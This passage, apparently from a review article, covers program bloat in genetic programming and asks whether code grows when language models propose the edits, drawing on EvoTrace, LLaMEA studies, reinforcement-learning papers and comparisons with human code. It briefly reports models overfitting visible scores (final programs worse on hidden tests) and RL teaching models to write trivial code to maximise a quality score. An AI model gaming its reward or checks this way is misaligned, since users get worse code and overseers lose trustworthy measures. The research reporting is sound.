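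E[change in mean size] = Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄

The covariance is the mean of ℓ·f minus the product of the two means. This is Price's theorem applied to program size. Replacing f with the penalized score f − c·ℓ gives

E[change in mean size] = (Cov(ℓ, f) − c·Var(ℓ)) / (f̄ − c·ℓ̄)

because the covariance of size with itself is its variance. The change is zero when the top line is zero, which requires

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

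For the three programs, the mean of ℓ·f is 470/3, or about 156.7, and the product of the means is 20 × 7 = 140, so the covariance is about 16.7. Dividing this by the variance of the sizes, about 66.7, gives c = 0.25, the value in the table that kept the mean size at 20. The computer has to recalculate c every generation because the covariance and variance change as the population evolves.

This coefficient is also the slope of the best straight line through a plot of fitness against size. In the example, the line predicts fitnesses of 4.5, 7 and 9.5. The smallest and largest programs are each half a point above the line, and the middle one is a point below it. Selection then favors programs that do well for their size, so the programs with fitnesses of 5 and 10 end up with equal scores. But early in a run, programs may need to grow before they can solve the problem, and holding the average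 size at its starting value can keep them too small.

The same equation allows for planned growth. To change the expected mean size by d nodes, the coefficient has to be

c = (Cov(ℓ, f) − d·f̄) / (Var(ℓ) − d·ℓ̄)

Reducing the average program size in the example population by one node takes a coefficient of about 0.273, slightly more than the 0.25 that holds it steady. In 500-generation runs on the 6-multiplexer, average size followed several planned targets, including a constant 150 nodes, a wave between 100 and 200 nodes, and a rise of one node per generation. Other runs let programs grow freely to 250 nodes and then held them there. The basic version, which has no target, let average size drift a little because each generation starts from whatever mean the previous one reached.

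The experiments in *Parsimony pressure made easy* (2008), Poli and McPhee's conference paper on the method, also kept average size under tight control. But the derivation is exact only for fitness-proportionate selection. For tournaments the formula is an approximation, because they use only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. The formula also controls only the average, so a population with a mean of 150 nodes can still contain some very large programs. It doesn't distinguish effective code from ineffective code either.

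### Controlling the whole range of lengths

Operator equalisation goes further by controlling how many programs of each length the population contains. Dignum and Poli (2008), in *Operator Equalisation and Bloat Free GP*, started from the finding that fitness stops depending on length beyond a certain point. They argued that the search should stay within the range of lengths where fitness still depends on length and a good solution is possible.

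Silva describes a later version that sets the range automatically. The computer sorts programs into bins by length and allots places to each bin in proportion to the average fitness of its programs. If a population of 500 has three bins with average fitnesses of 5, 6 and 10, the bins get 119, 143 and 238 places. A child enters if its bin has room. If the bin is full, the child has to beat every program in it. If no bin exists for its length, the child has to be the best program of the run so far, and the computer opens a new bin for it.

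Silva tested this on a practical problem, predicting how much of an oral drug dose reaches the bloodstream from 241 descriptors of the drug's molecule. Each run had 500 programs and 50 generations. Average length leveled off under operator equalisation but kept rising in standard genetic programming. Silva gives the lengths only in charts. In the charts of typical runs, the length axis extends to about 400 nodes for standard genetic programming and about 150 for operator equalisation.

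Silva mainly wanted to find out why operator equalisation worked, and guessed that two older methods already contained its main ingredients. Dynamic limits keep out long programs that aren't the best so far. Brood recombination breeds several pairs of children from the same two parents and keeps only the best two, which should keep out the tiny, useless programs that, according to the crossover bias theory, cause bloat. But the combination behaved nothing like operator equalisation. Brood recombination removed almost all the tiny programs and had only a minimal effect on bloat, which is evidence against crossover bias as the main cause of growth, at least on this problem.

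The charts showed a different explanation. Operator equalisation was giving nearly the same number of places to every length, which nobody had intended. This happened because nearly every generation contained a few programs with enormous errors. Suppose three length bins have average errors of 30, 32 and 35, and a fourth has an average error of a million. When errors are converted to fitness values, the first three bins have almost the same fitness and get equal shares.

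Silva then built a version that deliberately made the shares equal. It reached significantly better fitness on the training data than all the other methods, with about the same average length as the original version, but there was no significant difference on new data. Silva concluded that the method avoids bloat because it keeps searching among short programs long after better and longer ones have appeared. A follow-up paper, *The Importance of Being Flat* (Silva and Vanneschi, 2011), limited the finding about near-equal shares to complex curve-fitting problems.

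The disadvantage of operator equalisation is that the computer has to evaluate many children it then rejects, so each generation takes far more computation than a standard one. Silva compared the methods by generation and by solution length, without counting evaluations. The better training results may therefore partly reflect a longer search, as Silva acknowledges.

### What bloat costs the search

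Extra code can also slow evolution down. In *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) proved how much it does so on two artificial problems. Their system keeps a single program and replaces it with a mutated copy if the copy is no worse. In the MAJORITY problem, a program is a tree in which each leaf is one of n variables, in plain or negated form. A variable earns a point if its plain form appears at least once and at least as often as its negated form.

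Suppose a variable appears twice in plain form and five times negated, so it scores nothing. Without bloat control, a mutation can add a sixth negated copy without lowering the program's score, which moves the program further from its goal. Lexicographic parsimony pressure rejects that child because it is larger and no better, but accepts any child that differs only by losing one of the seven copies. These deletions remove the surplus negated copies, and the variable then needs at most one new plain copy to score its point.

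With this control, the expected number of steps grows in proportion to T + n log n, where T is the number of leaves in the initial tree. For the search without it, Doerr and colleagues proved an upper bound of order T log T + n (log n)³ and a lower bound of order T + n log n. For a thousand variables and a small initial tree, the upper bound is about 48 times the figure with control, ignoring the constants that the proofs leave open. But the lower bound is of the same order as the figure with control, so bloat could add few steps on this problem.

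In the other problem, ORDER, a variable earns a point if its plain form appears before any negated copy. With control, the time is the same as for MAJORITY. Without control, the best bound in the paper is proportional to n times the largest size the tree reaches during the run, so it is of little use unless something else limits that size. Both problems are far simpler than practical genetic programming. They involve no crossover, and the score depends on which symbols a tree contains, not on the result of running it.

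### Extracting the effective code

All the methods so far change how programs evolve. The alternative is to let programs bloat and then extract the part that matters. Banzhaf and Bakurov's *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* describes how to do this for programs that predict a number from a table of data.

To score a program, the computer has to calculate the output of every branch on every row of the training data. The method saves these outputs and looks for pairs of branches that give the same results to five decimal places. It replaces the largest branch that has a match with the smallest branch that matches it, and repeats until no pairs are left. In (x + 1) − 0, for example, the whole tree matches the branch x + 1, so x + 1 replaces it. The method also finds matches in distant parts of a tree, such as x + x + x in one place and 3·x in another. A simplifier that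 only applied local rules, such as deleting "− 0", could miss these.

Banzhaf and Bakurov tried the method on five real datasets, with 100 programs, 100 generations and no depth limit. The extracted programs were on average a third to a half the size of the originals. This reduction is modest compared with Langdon's 6-multiplexer tree from generation 400, in which less than 1% of the nodes were effective. Langdon's tree had evolved for four times as many generations, and logic puzzles probably also produce more removable code, since a branch can easily become constant when it can only be 0 or 1.

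Even after the ineffective code was removed, the extracted programs grew over the run, though much more slowly than the full trees. Nordin and Banzhaf (1995) argued in *Complexity Compression and Evolution* that evolution has a built-in pressure toward short solutions, which is visible when ineffective code isn't counted. Under the protection theory, this pressure would arise because crossover hits a small effective part less often. The later runs show that the pressure, if it exists, doesn't always prevent growth. However, some of the growth may have been useful, because prediction errors were still falling.

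An approximate version of the method also merges branches whose outputs are close but not identical. It shrank programs by a factor of 10 to 20 but made them considerably less accurate. The best programs lost nearly all the improvement they had made during evolution. In one example from Slump, a small dataset, the rougher approximations were single nodes, which are easy to read but of little use for prediction.

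Even the exact version can change what a program does, because it compares branches only on the training data. The Slump dataset has 103 rows, and the method uses about 72 of them. If a term equals zero in all 72, the method deletes it, and the shorter program may give a different answer on a row outside the training data. A reviewer who reads the extracted program learns how the original behaves on the training data, but could be misled about how it behaves elsewhere.

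### Can people understand evolved code?

A smaller program isn't necessarily readable. The most direct studies with human readers come from automatic bug repair, in which a tool searches for a change that makes a faulty program pass its tests. One such tool, GenProg, evolves patches through genetic programming and then simplifies them by removing edits that aren't needed to pass the tests.

Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012), in *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, compared these patches with human ones for 32 real bugs in large open-source programs. They recruited 41 students and 116 people online, and kept the 102 participants whose accuracy wasn't far below the student average. Each participant saw 23 fifty-line extracts of C code and answered a question about each, such as what value a variable has at a certain line. There was no time limit. The questions were hard, and the students averaged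 53.8% correct.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of patch (p = 0.066), though the study may have been too small to establish a real difference. Compared with the original faulty code, people took 20.9% longer to reach a correct answer on human patches that the projects had kept, and 10.6% less time on machine patches with automatically written comments. The difference between these two kinds of patch was statistically significant (p < 0.048). Machine patches without the comments saved no time on average.

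The comments probably account for much of the advantage. They described exactly what each patch changed, in the form "if X, do Y instead of Z", while the human patches came with the programmer's commit message. Fry and colleagues did not test human patches with the automatic comments, so the experiment can't show that evolved code is easier to read than human code. It does suggest that a precise description of a change helps readers, whether a person or a program wrote the change.

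One bug in the PHP interpreter shows how much a study of this kind can leave out. A function that compared two pieces of text stopped too early when one was shorter. The human patch deleted the three lines responsible. GenProg's patch altered a different function, which trims characters from the end of text, and left behind a loop that no longer did anything. Both patches passed the test for the bug and 8,471 others. Participants were 6.05% more accurate on the documented machine patch than on the original code, and 0.25% less accurate on the human patch.

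However, the trimming function used to shorten the text once for each matching character at the end, and after GenProg's patch it always shortens it exactly once. Text ending in three spaces would presumably come out wrong. Fry and colleagues deliberately set correctness aside and asked people to trace what the code does. Inspecting code also means judging whether it is correct, and a reader could answer a tracing question perfectly without noticing that the patch had broken something.

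Fry and colleagues also looked for properties of the code that predicted whether people would answer correctly. A statistical model correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of the 2,109 answers, but it took 17 properties to account for 90% of the variation in the data. The number of comments was not a particularly good predictor, even though the automatic comments made a clear difference, so a comment's content seems to matter more than its presence.

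People find evolved patches less acceptable than patches modeled on human fixes. It Will Never Work in Theory's *automatic patch generation learned from human written patches* (2013) summarizes a study by Kim and colleagues, who built a repair tool called PAR around templates drawn from human fixes. PAR produced patches for 27 of 119 real bugs, compared with 16 for GenProg, which evolves its patches. In a study with 89 students and 164 developers, participants also found PAR's patches more acceptable than GenProg's. Acceptability is subjective and may partly reflect familiarity, but it affects whether a patch gets merged.

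Generated patches might still help programmers who don't want to adopt them unchanged. *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* argues that they point to the faulty code and suggest possible fixes, while the developer decides what to use. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* reports an experiment on this idea. Two groups of developers fixed bugs in C programs, knowing which line was faulty. One group also received five generated patches for that line, all of which had passed validation but only one of which was correct. This group did not produce more correct fixes than the other or work faster. Its members concentrated on understanding the bug and how the patches related to the original code, so having a correct one-line fix did not save them the work of understanding the program.

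## Do programs still bloat when a language model proposes the changes?

Since 2023, researchers have built systems that keep the selection step of genetic programming but replace random crossover and mutation with a language model that takes a program as input and makes targeted changes. This removes some causes of bloat, leaves others in place and may add a new one.

### How the loop works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. It beat the best-known results on several mathematical problems. Later systems work in much the same way, and Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, divide the loop into four stages:

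1. A database stores programs together with their scores.
2. The system picks one or more parents, usually favoring high scores.
3. It puts the parents' code into a prompt and asks a language model for a modified version. If there are several parents, the model tries to combine their ideas.
4. The system runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, applies the loop to open mathematical problems and to making computer systems more efficient. OpenEvolve is a similar open-source system that evolves several populations separately to preserve variety. LLaMEA evolves complete optimization algorithms, programs that search for the input that gives a function its best value. In its simplest form, it starts with one program, repeatedly asks for one changed version, and keeps the better of the two. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026),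 all of these systems by default get each new program from a single request to the model, which can't run any code before it answers.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a program that sorted a whole list although it needed only the top fifth. The model replaced the sort with a faster function that finds the largest items and leaves the rest in any order. Crossover, which swaps random branches between programs, would almost never produce that change.

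### Which causes of bloat remain

Claims about what the theories of bloat imply for these systems rest mostly on argument. The experiments that distinguished between the theories were done in genetic programming, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a language model proposing the changes.

Crossover bias doesn't explain bloat when a language model proposes the changes. It depends on random swaps that keep producing one-node programs, and a model prompted to improve a program doesn't return a single node such as x.

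The protection theory is also much weaker here. Ineffective code protects a program from crossover only because crossover cuts at random points, whereas a model can target the code that matters. In many of these systems, a good program also stays in the database until a better one replaces it, so it doesn't need undamaged children to survive. A weaker form of protection may remain, since models make mistakes and a mistake in code that never runs does no harm. Sean Luke's depth theory is weaker too, because a model doesn't choose its cutting points at random.

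Removal bias probably persists in a different form. Adding a second search method beside an existing one is fairly safe because the program can keep the better result, whereas deleting a method risks losing something useful. The edits that Pelleriti and colleagues classified provide some evidence for this. Edits that added a new component and kept the old logic were 1.21 times as common in the ancestry of the best final programs as among edits in general. But most edits did several things at once, so the new component may not have caused the gain. Deletion can also help. In one run, the score improved after the model removed the final phase of the search and adjusted some settings.

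The counting theory still applies in principle, because it assumes only that the score is fixed and programs can be any length. There are far more long ways than short ways to write the same function. Pelleriti and colleagues showed that a model finds alternatives easily. They took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best program during a run and sent each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never reproduced the original program, but its alternatives typically reached 76% of the original's score. It is uncertain whether a model drifts toward the long alternatives, because it doesn't draw evenly from all possible programs. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) reports that programs with equal scores often differed only superficially, for example in their variable names.

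### A new source of growth

Language models also remove a safeguard. Standard crossover doesn't change the average program size, so any growth has to come from selection. Nothing guarantees that for a model's edits. In the full form of Price's theorem, the expected change in mean size has two parts:

E[change in mean size] = Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄ + D

A language model's editing habits directly affect program length, even when selection doesn't favor longer programs. D is how much larger a child is than its selected parent, on average, and it is zero for standard crossover. If selection ignores length and a model adds an average of two lines per edit, D is two, and a 50-line program grows to an average of 250 lines after 100 successive edits. If the model removes more than it adds, D is negative and programs shrink.

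Those habits come largely from human code, and they could either limit bloat or add to it. A model is unlikely to write thousands of lines and then multiply their result by zero, as happened in Langdon's trees, because people don't write code that way. But it may add the comments, input checks and helper functions that people do write, even where the task doesn't need them.

FunSearch includes a form of parsimony pressure. According to *FunBO* (2024), it groups programs by score, favors groups with high scores and then favors shorter programs within the chosen group. This is close to lexicographic parsimony pressure, except that a longer program can still be chosen. The prompts therefore tend to contain short examples, which might encourage the model to write short programs. *X-evolve* (2025) dropped the preference because current models tended to be verbose and short examples didn't control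 the length of what they wrote. It gives no measured comparison to support this, but the explanation suggests that a model's tendency to write long programs can outweigh the examples in the prompt.

### Repeated editing without selection

One way to study those habits is to remove selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models edit small programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each run accepted 300 valid edits in a row, regardless of their effect on the program's behavior. The main experiment used a small Gemini model with 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs.

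The model mostly returned to programs it had already produced. Half the runs visited about ten or fewer different program structures in 300 edits, and many ended up alternating between two programs. Random mutation visited about 143 structures on average. Gurkan and colleagues had to cap the randomly mutated trees at four levels, because unlimited growth would have inflated the number of different programs.

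They counted structures and didn't focus on length, but programs with the same structure have the same number of nodes, because they differ only in details such as "left" or "right". A program that keeps returning to the same ten structures may have grown at first, but it can't keep growing, so repeated editing by a model doesn't have to lead to bloat.

The result depends heavily on the instruction and the model. Runs prompted for "a small mutation" visited fewer than two structures on average, while runs prompted for "exploratory modifications" visited 140, about as many as random mutation. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 225. Models that reasoned before answering explored more than their counterparts that didn't, though each model was run only once per instruction. Current coding models usually reason, so they may revisit the same structures less than this experiment suggests. The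 programming language was also tiny, with no comments, helper functions or error handling to add.

### Growth when a score selects the programs

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, analyzed programs from LLaMEA and a similar system called Evolution of Heuristics. The programs had to minimize mathematical functions, pack items into bins as they arrived, or guide the search for a short route through a set of cities. The main measure of size was the number of code tokens, meaning the individual words and symbols in a program.

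Token counts tended to rise as the systems kept prompting the models. The trend was clearest for LLaMEA with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The study charts these counts but gives no overall growth ratio, so the direction of the trend is clearer than its rate.

More complex programs tended to score better at minimizing functions and packing bins, but worse on the route problem. These correlations don't show that complexity itself helped or hurt. Later programs in a run have gone through more rounds of both selection and additions, so size and score can rise together even if the additions do nothing. On the route problem, one version of LLaMEA found a nearly optimal solution within 20 attempts and then stopped improving. If its later programs kept getting longer, that would be bloat in the original sense, and it could produce a negative correlation on its own.

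### Asking for simpler code

*Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (van Stein, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a second LLaMEA study, tested different instructions. It used o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, to evolve optimization algorithms. The study compared six versions of LLaMEA, with five runs of 100 programs each.

One version always told the model to "refine and simplify" the selected program, and its token counts stayed fairly stable or fell. Another version used the same population size and selection rule but told the model what percentage of the code to change, and its programs sometimes grew and sometimes shrank, in small steps. These two versions come closest to isolating the instruction's effect, and they suggest that asking for simpler code restrains growth, although the instructions differed in more than the word "simplify".

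The best algorithms came from a version that alternated between the "simplify" instruction and a request for an entirely new program. It kept only one program at a time and replaced it only when a new one did better. According to van Stein and colleagues, this version avoided bloat while its scores kept improving, whereas programs from other versions often became more complex without a proportional gain. The "simplify" instruction alone doesn't explain the result, because a version with the same two instructions but a larger population, and no guarantee of keeping the best program, did worse. The ranking is tentative because each version was run only five times.

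Unlike hoist or shrink mutation, a model told to simplify can look for redundant code before it deletes anything. It can still be wrong, and the mistake shows up only if it lowers the score. If no test covers a rare case, the model can delete the code for that case without lowering the score.

### EvoTrace

The largest set of measurements is EvoTrace, a dataset that Pelleriti and colleagues built from 121 runs. The runs covered four systems, including OpenEvolve, and five language models on 16 tasks. Six tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles into a space, and ten came from programming contests. Each run lasted 100 iterations and produced roughly one new program per iteration.

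On the mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a typical run was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On the contest tasks, both ratios were about 1.0, which Pelleriti and colleagues link to the large starting programs that the models refined in place.

Scores improved over the runs, so the extra third isn't all bloat. To find out how much is bloat, someone would have to delete parts of the final programs and score them again. Pelleriti and colleagues ran a different experiment that partly answers the question. They took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numerical constants, trying 24 settings for each program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared with the end of the run, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final score. In those 13 cases, any new structure the search added after that point wasn't needed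 to reach that score. But this doesn't mean the final programs were longer than the tuned ones.

About 30% of the lines that models added restored a line deleted from an ancestor of the program, typically five iterations earlier. In one run, the model changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back four iterations later, and then deleted and restored it again. The 30% is an upper estimate of exact restorations because it includes comments and lines that matched a deleted line except for their numbers. The share rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some rise is unsurprising because deleted lines accumulate as a run goes on.

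This churn differs from the bloat in Langdon's runs, where useless code piled up. In EvoTrace, lines are added and removed while the program's length may hardly change. That makes the program's history harder for a reviewer to follow, whereas bloat makes the final program longer.

Liang and colleagues showed a run of 50 programs to eight engineers and researchers. The participants felt overwhelmed by the scores and code, and couldn't easily tell which strategies the programs used or whether a change had helped. Two of them found the model's short descriptions of its own changes the most useful information, much as precise comments had helped readers of automatic bug fixes.

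Stable length doesn't guarantee quality either. Programs typically didn't grow at all on the contest tasks, but Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored 30 results from those tasks on hidden tests and found that in nine of them, the final program did worse than the starting program, even though its visible score had improved.

### Why the small ratios are weak evidence

Growth of a third is small next to the million-node trees in Langdon's runs, but the runs in EvoTrace were also far shorter. Langdon's main long-term experiment produced 500 programs in every generation, while a run of 100 iterations tests only about 100 programs, a fifth of one generation.

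It is better to compare runs by the number of edits in a program's ancestry, because growth accumulates from parent to child. In EvoTrace, the best final program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks, and four on the contest tasks. Most edits did not contribute to that program. Six edits correspond to about six generations of genetic programming, and classical runs stopped that early would often show little bloat too.

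Growth by a factor of 1.33 over six edits isn't especially low. It is about 5% per edit, and at that rate a program would double in length roughly every 15 edits and be more than 100 times its original length after 100. There is no evidence that this rate would continue. The first edits may add the obvious missing parts, leaving less to add later, and growth can be close to zero once a program is already large, as in the contest programs. Longer programs also require more computation, because the model has to read the parent and sometimes write out the entire child. That gives users a reason to limit length, and the maximum response size limits it further when the model has to rewrite the whole program.

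Longer experiments are possible, since FunSearch originally needed a few million evaluations, according to van Stein and Kotthoff's team. Comparing program lengths in runs of that size, with and without the preference for short programs, would be much more informative about bloat than another set of 100-iteration runs. The results may also differ for newer designs such as *AgenticEvolve*, in which an agent develops each program through its own experiments before the formal evaluation, so one step can involve many edits.

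### Does training on passing tests lengthen code?

Selection also shapes the language models themselves. In reinforcement learning that rewards passing automated tests, a model writes several programs for a task, and training makes it more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. Each round changes the kinds of programs the model tends to write, rather than breeding new programs from earlier ones.

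The size equation still gives a useful approximation. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 programs pass and average 30 lines, while the 40 that fail average 20. The overall average is 26 lines. Training the model only to imitate the passing programs would raise the average to 30. If the passing programs were shorter than the failing ones, the average would fall. Training on passing programs therefore increases length only if longer programs pass more often. That could happen because longer programs handle more special cases, which would be useful growth, or because models write more code when their approach is correct.

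*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites work showing a separate bias in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, which artificially lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. GRPO averages the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty. But a response usually contains reasoning as well as code, and the reasoning can grow while the program stays the same length.

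No published study seems to have tracked code length during this kind of training, though a few papers come close. Kadam reviewed 628 studies on improving generated code, covering work up to October 2026, and knew of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on programming tasks with several rewards. They measured the code separately from the rest of each response and found that code length was broadly similar across the training methods. One method gave models extra reward for writing programs that differed from one another. Models could have padded their code to try to earn that reward, but this method did not produce systematically longer code. The comparison doesn't follow length over time, though, so it could miss a change common to all the methods.

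In the same experiments, when the reward depended only on correctness, the programs a model wrote for a task became more alike in 57% of comparisons and more varied in 36%. This training therefore tended to concentrate a model on fewer ways of solving a problem. Under the counting theory, the programs would instead become more varied as the population drifted through ever longer equivalents.

Other results measure something related to length:

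- In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which rewarded programs that a proof checker accepted, average responses on one task shrank from about 3,950 to 1,300 tokens during training. The programs remained complete and more of them passed the checker. Shorter reasoning may account for most of the reduction.
- *CoRe-Code* (2026) reports that its reinforcement learning method lowered cyclomatic complexity on most benchmarks. A program can have fewer branches and still be longer.
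- *CoRT* (2025) counted the separate blocks of code that models wrote while solving mathematics problems. The average fell from 4.4 to about 3.5 in one version of the training and rose from 1.9 to about 2.7 in another, so it moved toward roughly three from both directions.

None of these papers found the steady growth that a strong bloat effect would produce, but they weren't designed to look for it. The models were also mostly small, and the tasks were short. A few unnecessary lines matter little in a single function, and their effect might only show in a large codebase.

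If training did lengthen code, rewarding short or simple programs could counteract that, but it would carry the same danger of collapse into trivial programs as an excessive parsimony coefficient. Kadam found cases in which reinforcement learning on a single automatic quality score taught models to write trivial code.

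## Is code written by language models longer or more complex than human code?

Studies seem to disagree about code written once for a single task. The largest comparison found that models write functions about half as long as those people write. Other studies found that models write needlessly complex code, or that stronger models write more bloated code than weaker ones. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. When generated and human programs both have to pass the same tests, the generated ones aren't consistently longer, and the evidence that they are more complex is mixed.

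### Functions from real projects

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, from about 34,000 GitHub projects, with versions written by three language models. Each model received a function's first line, which lists its inputs, and its docstring, which briefly describes what the function does. The model then wrote the rest. In all three languages, every model's functions had roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human versions.

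This would be impressive economy if both versions did the same job, but the comparison didn't test whether they did. The docstrings were short, averaging about 25 words and symbols in Python and Java, and a function in a working project often does things that its docstring leaves out. Suppose the docstring is "Return the port number stored in a configuration file" and the human version is:

```python
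def read_port(path):
    if not os.path.exists(path):
        return 8080
    with open(path) as f:
        text = f.read().strip()
    if not text:
        return 8080
    port = int(text)
    if port > 65535:
        raise ValueError("port out of range")
    return port
```

A model that sees only the docstring and the first line could reasonably write:

```python
def read_port(path):
    with open(path) as f:
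        return int(f.read())
```

The human version has 11 lines and a complexity of 4, while the short version has 3 lines and a complexity of 1. The short version does what the docstring asks, but it crashes if the file is missing or empty. The eight extra lines in the human version handle cases that someone presumably ran into, so they aren't bloat.

Improta and colleagues warn that generated code which leaves out error handling and edge cases can fail in ways that tests don't catch. They present this as a concern rather than a measured result, so it is only a plausible explanation for the missing half. It fits their finding that unused inputs were a typical fault in the generated functions. Since the models had the list of inputs, an unused input may mean the model skipped part of the job.

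The study also used fairly old models. The OpenAI model used for Python and Java was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the other models were small by current standards. Unlike a coding agent, none of them could look at the rest of the project. The researchers capped answers at 512 tokens, but that is about six times the length of an average human function, so the cap probably explains little of the gap in length. They also ran a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set chosen because it was prone to problems, and automatic checks flagged faults in about two-thirds of its answers. That result is about faults on difficult tasks, so it doesn't show whether newer models still write such short functions.

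### Programs that pass the same tests

Programming exercises allow a fairer comparison, because the problem statement describes the whole task and automatic tests check the answer. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared human Python code with code from GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen 3.5. They used 1,735 exercises from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, and 1,000 functions from open-source projects. All the human code dated from before 2022, when few programmers used language models. For each exercise, they used the human solution with the most upvotes, which set a high standard for the generated code. About 95% of the generated exercise solutions passed the tests, and Ye and colleagues discarded the rest.

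The researchers scored each program with a statistical model of readability, which combines features such as naming, layout and the variety of symbols. They had fitted the model to 360 pieces of code that people had labeled as readable or not. It matched those labels about 74% of the time, so its scores are only a rough guide.

On the exercises, the generated program scored higher than the human one in 51% of comparisons. Claude 4.6 scored higher in 58% of its comparisons and GPT-5 in 42%. On the open-source functions, the generated code scored higher in 57%. But those functions had no tests, so the generated code may have left out edge cases, which would likely make it easier to read.

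Code with similar average scores can have different problems, so two of the researchers also read code from 1,000 of the tasks. For each task, they compared the highest-scoring generated version with the human one and labeled the problems in whichever scored lower. Excessive complexity, which includes convoluted logic and deep nesting, was the most common problem in the generated code, with 48 cases.

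Excessive complexity accounts for a third of the labels on generated code (48 of 144) and just under a fifth of those on human code (41 of 221). These shares are a safer comparison than the raw counts, because the human version scored lower in 733 pairs and the generated version in only 267. Dividing the counts by those numbers doesn't work either, because there are far fewer labels than programs, which suggests that many programs got no label.

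The other labels suggest that models tend to write too much and people too little. Human code lacked a needed comment in 60 cases, compared with 10 for generated code. Generated code had redundant comments in 24 cases, compared with three for human code. The readers also found duplicate variables and unexplained calls to unfamiliar libraries. However, they labeled only the lower-scoring program in each pair, so the labels show what tends to be wrong with generated code when it reads worse than human code, but not how often generated code is too complex.

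The wording of the request has some effect on readability. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues gave Claude 4.6 a set of 328 short problems, each in 16 versions. Adding a description of the desired style to a bare request improved the readability score, as did a list of things to avoid. But the prompt variations together explained less than 30% of the differences in readability, so prompting alone is unlikely to account for the disagreement between studies.

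Other comparisons with human solutions give mixed results. On the hardest problems in the *PROBE* (2026) benchmark, models' solutions were shorter than the human ones and had much lower cyclomatic complexity. But most models solved only a handful of these problems, and those may have been the ones with short solutions. The pattern was weaker for GPT-4.1 mini, which solved the most.

Kadam cites one comparison in which models wrote code that was "shorter yet more complicated" than the reference solutions. In another, Gemini Pro, ChatGPT, Codex and Falcon all wrote Java with more code smells than professional programmers did, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. Code smells are patterns that often indicate poor design, such as an overlong function. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) describes research in which generated Python could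 have fewer likely bugs than human solutions, but on harder contest problems could contain serious structural faults that were uncommon in human code.

If generated code becomes needlessly complex mainly on hard tasks, a benchmark of easy exercises would miss the problem. But models also fail most often on hard tasks, and the structure of failed programs is poor evidence about the structure of working ones.

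### Changes to existing projects

Agents often change existing software. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests this with 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the goal is to pass the tests for a later version. The projects' developers took an average of 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes) to get from the old version to the later one. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent edits the code to meet them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

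Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and compared the models' code with the developers' on the tasks the models solved. All 20 models tended to change fewer lines than the developers had. All 20 also scored worse on the Maintainability Index, although 15 of them scored better on Pylint, a tool that checks Python code against coding conventions. They conclude that the developers' extra lines went toward better structure.

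They may be right, but the prompt favored small changes by telling the second agent to make only the necessary changes and not to expand the scope. The developers had no such restriction, and over almost eight months they probably added and reorganized things that no test required. Most models also solved fewer than half of the tasks, so the comparison covers mainly the easier ones.

Smaller changes went with a lower index. This is possible even though the index mostly tracks length, because the number of changed lines is different from the length of the resulting code. A developer who moves half of a 200-line file into a new file deletes 100 lines and adds 100. By Microsoft's formula, halving the length gives each file an index 6.6 points higher than the original's, before counting the other terms. An agent that adds 20 lines to the original file changes a tenth as many lines and lowers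 the index by about a point. Chen and colleagues compare how often each side scored better, not by how much, so the typical difference in the index could be small.

The benchmark's main score, EvoScore, is based on tests instead. After each round, it uses the share of the gap to the developers' version that the agents have closed:

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀)

Here n is the number of tests the code passes now, n₀ the number it passed at the start and n* the number the developers' version passes. If a project starts with 50 passing tests and the developers' version passes 100, code that passes 80 gets 0.6. A different formula applies if the code passes fewer tests than it did at the start. EvoScore averages these values and can give later rounds more weight, so an agent loses points if its early edits make later work harder.

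The agents often broke tests that had previously passed. Most models avoided this in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided it in more than half. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show that the code was more complex than human code. EvoScore compares the agents only with the developers' finished version, so it doesn't measure how many tests people would have broken during development.

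### Do stronger models write more bloated code?

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, claim that models write increasingly bloated code as they become more capable. They gave five models the same 90 competition problems and used an automatic tool to count code smells, with one correct human solution per problem for comparison. The claim rests mainly on the number of functions that exceeded a recommended length:

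| Author of the solutions | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7 | 7 |
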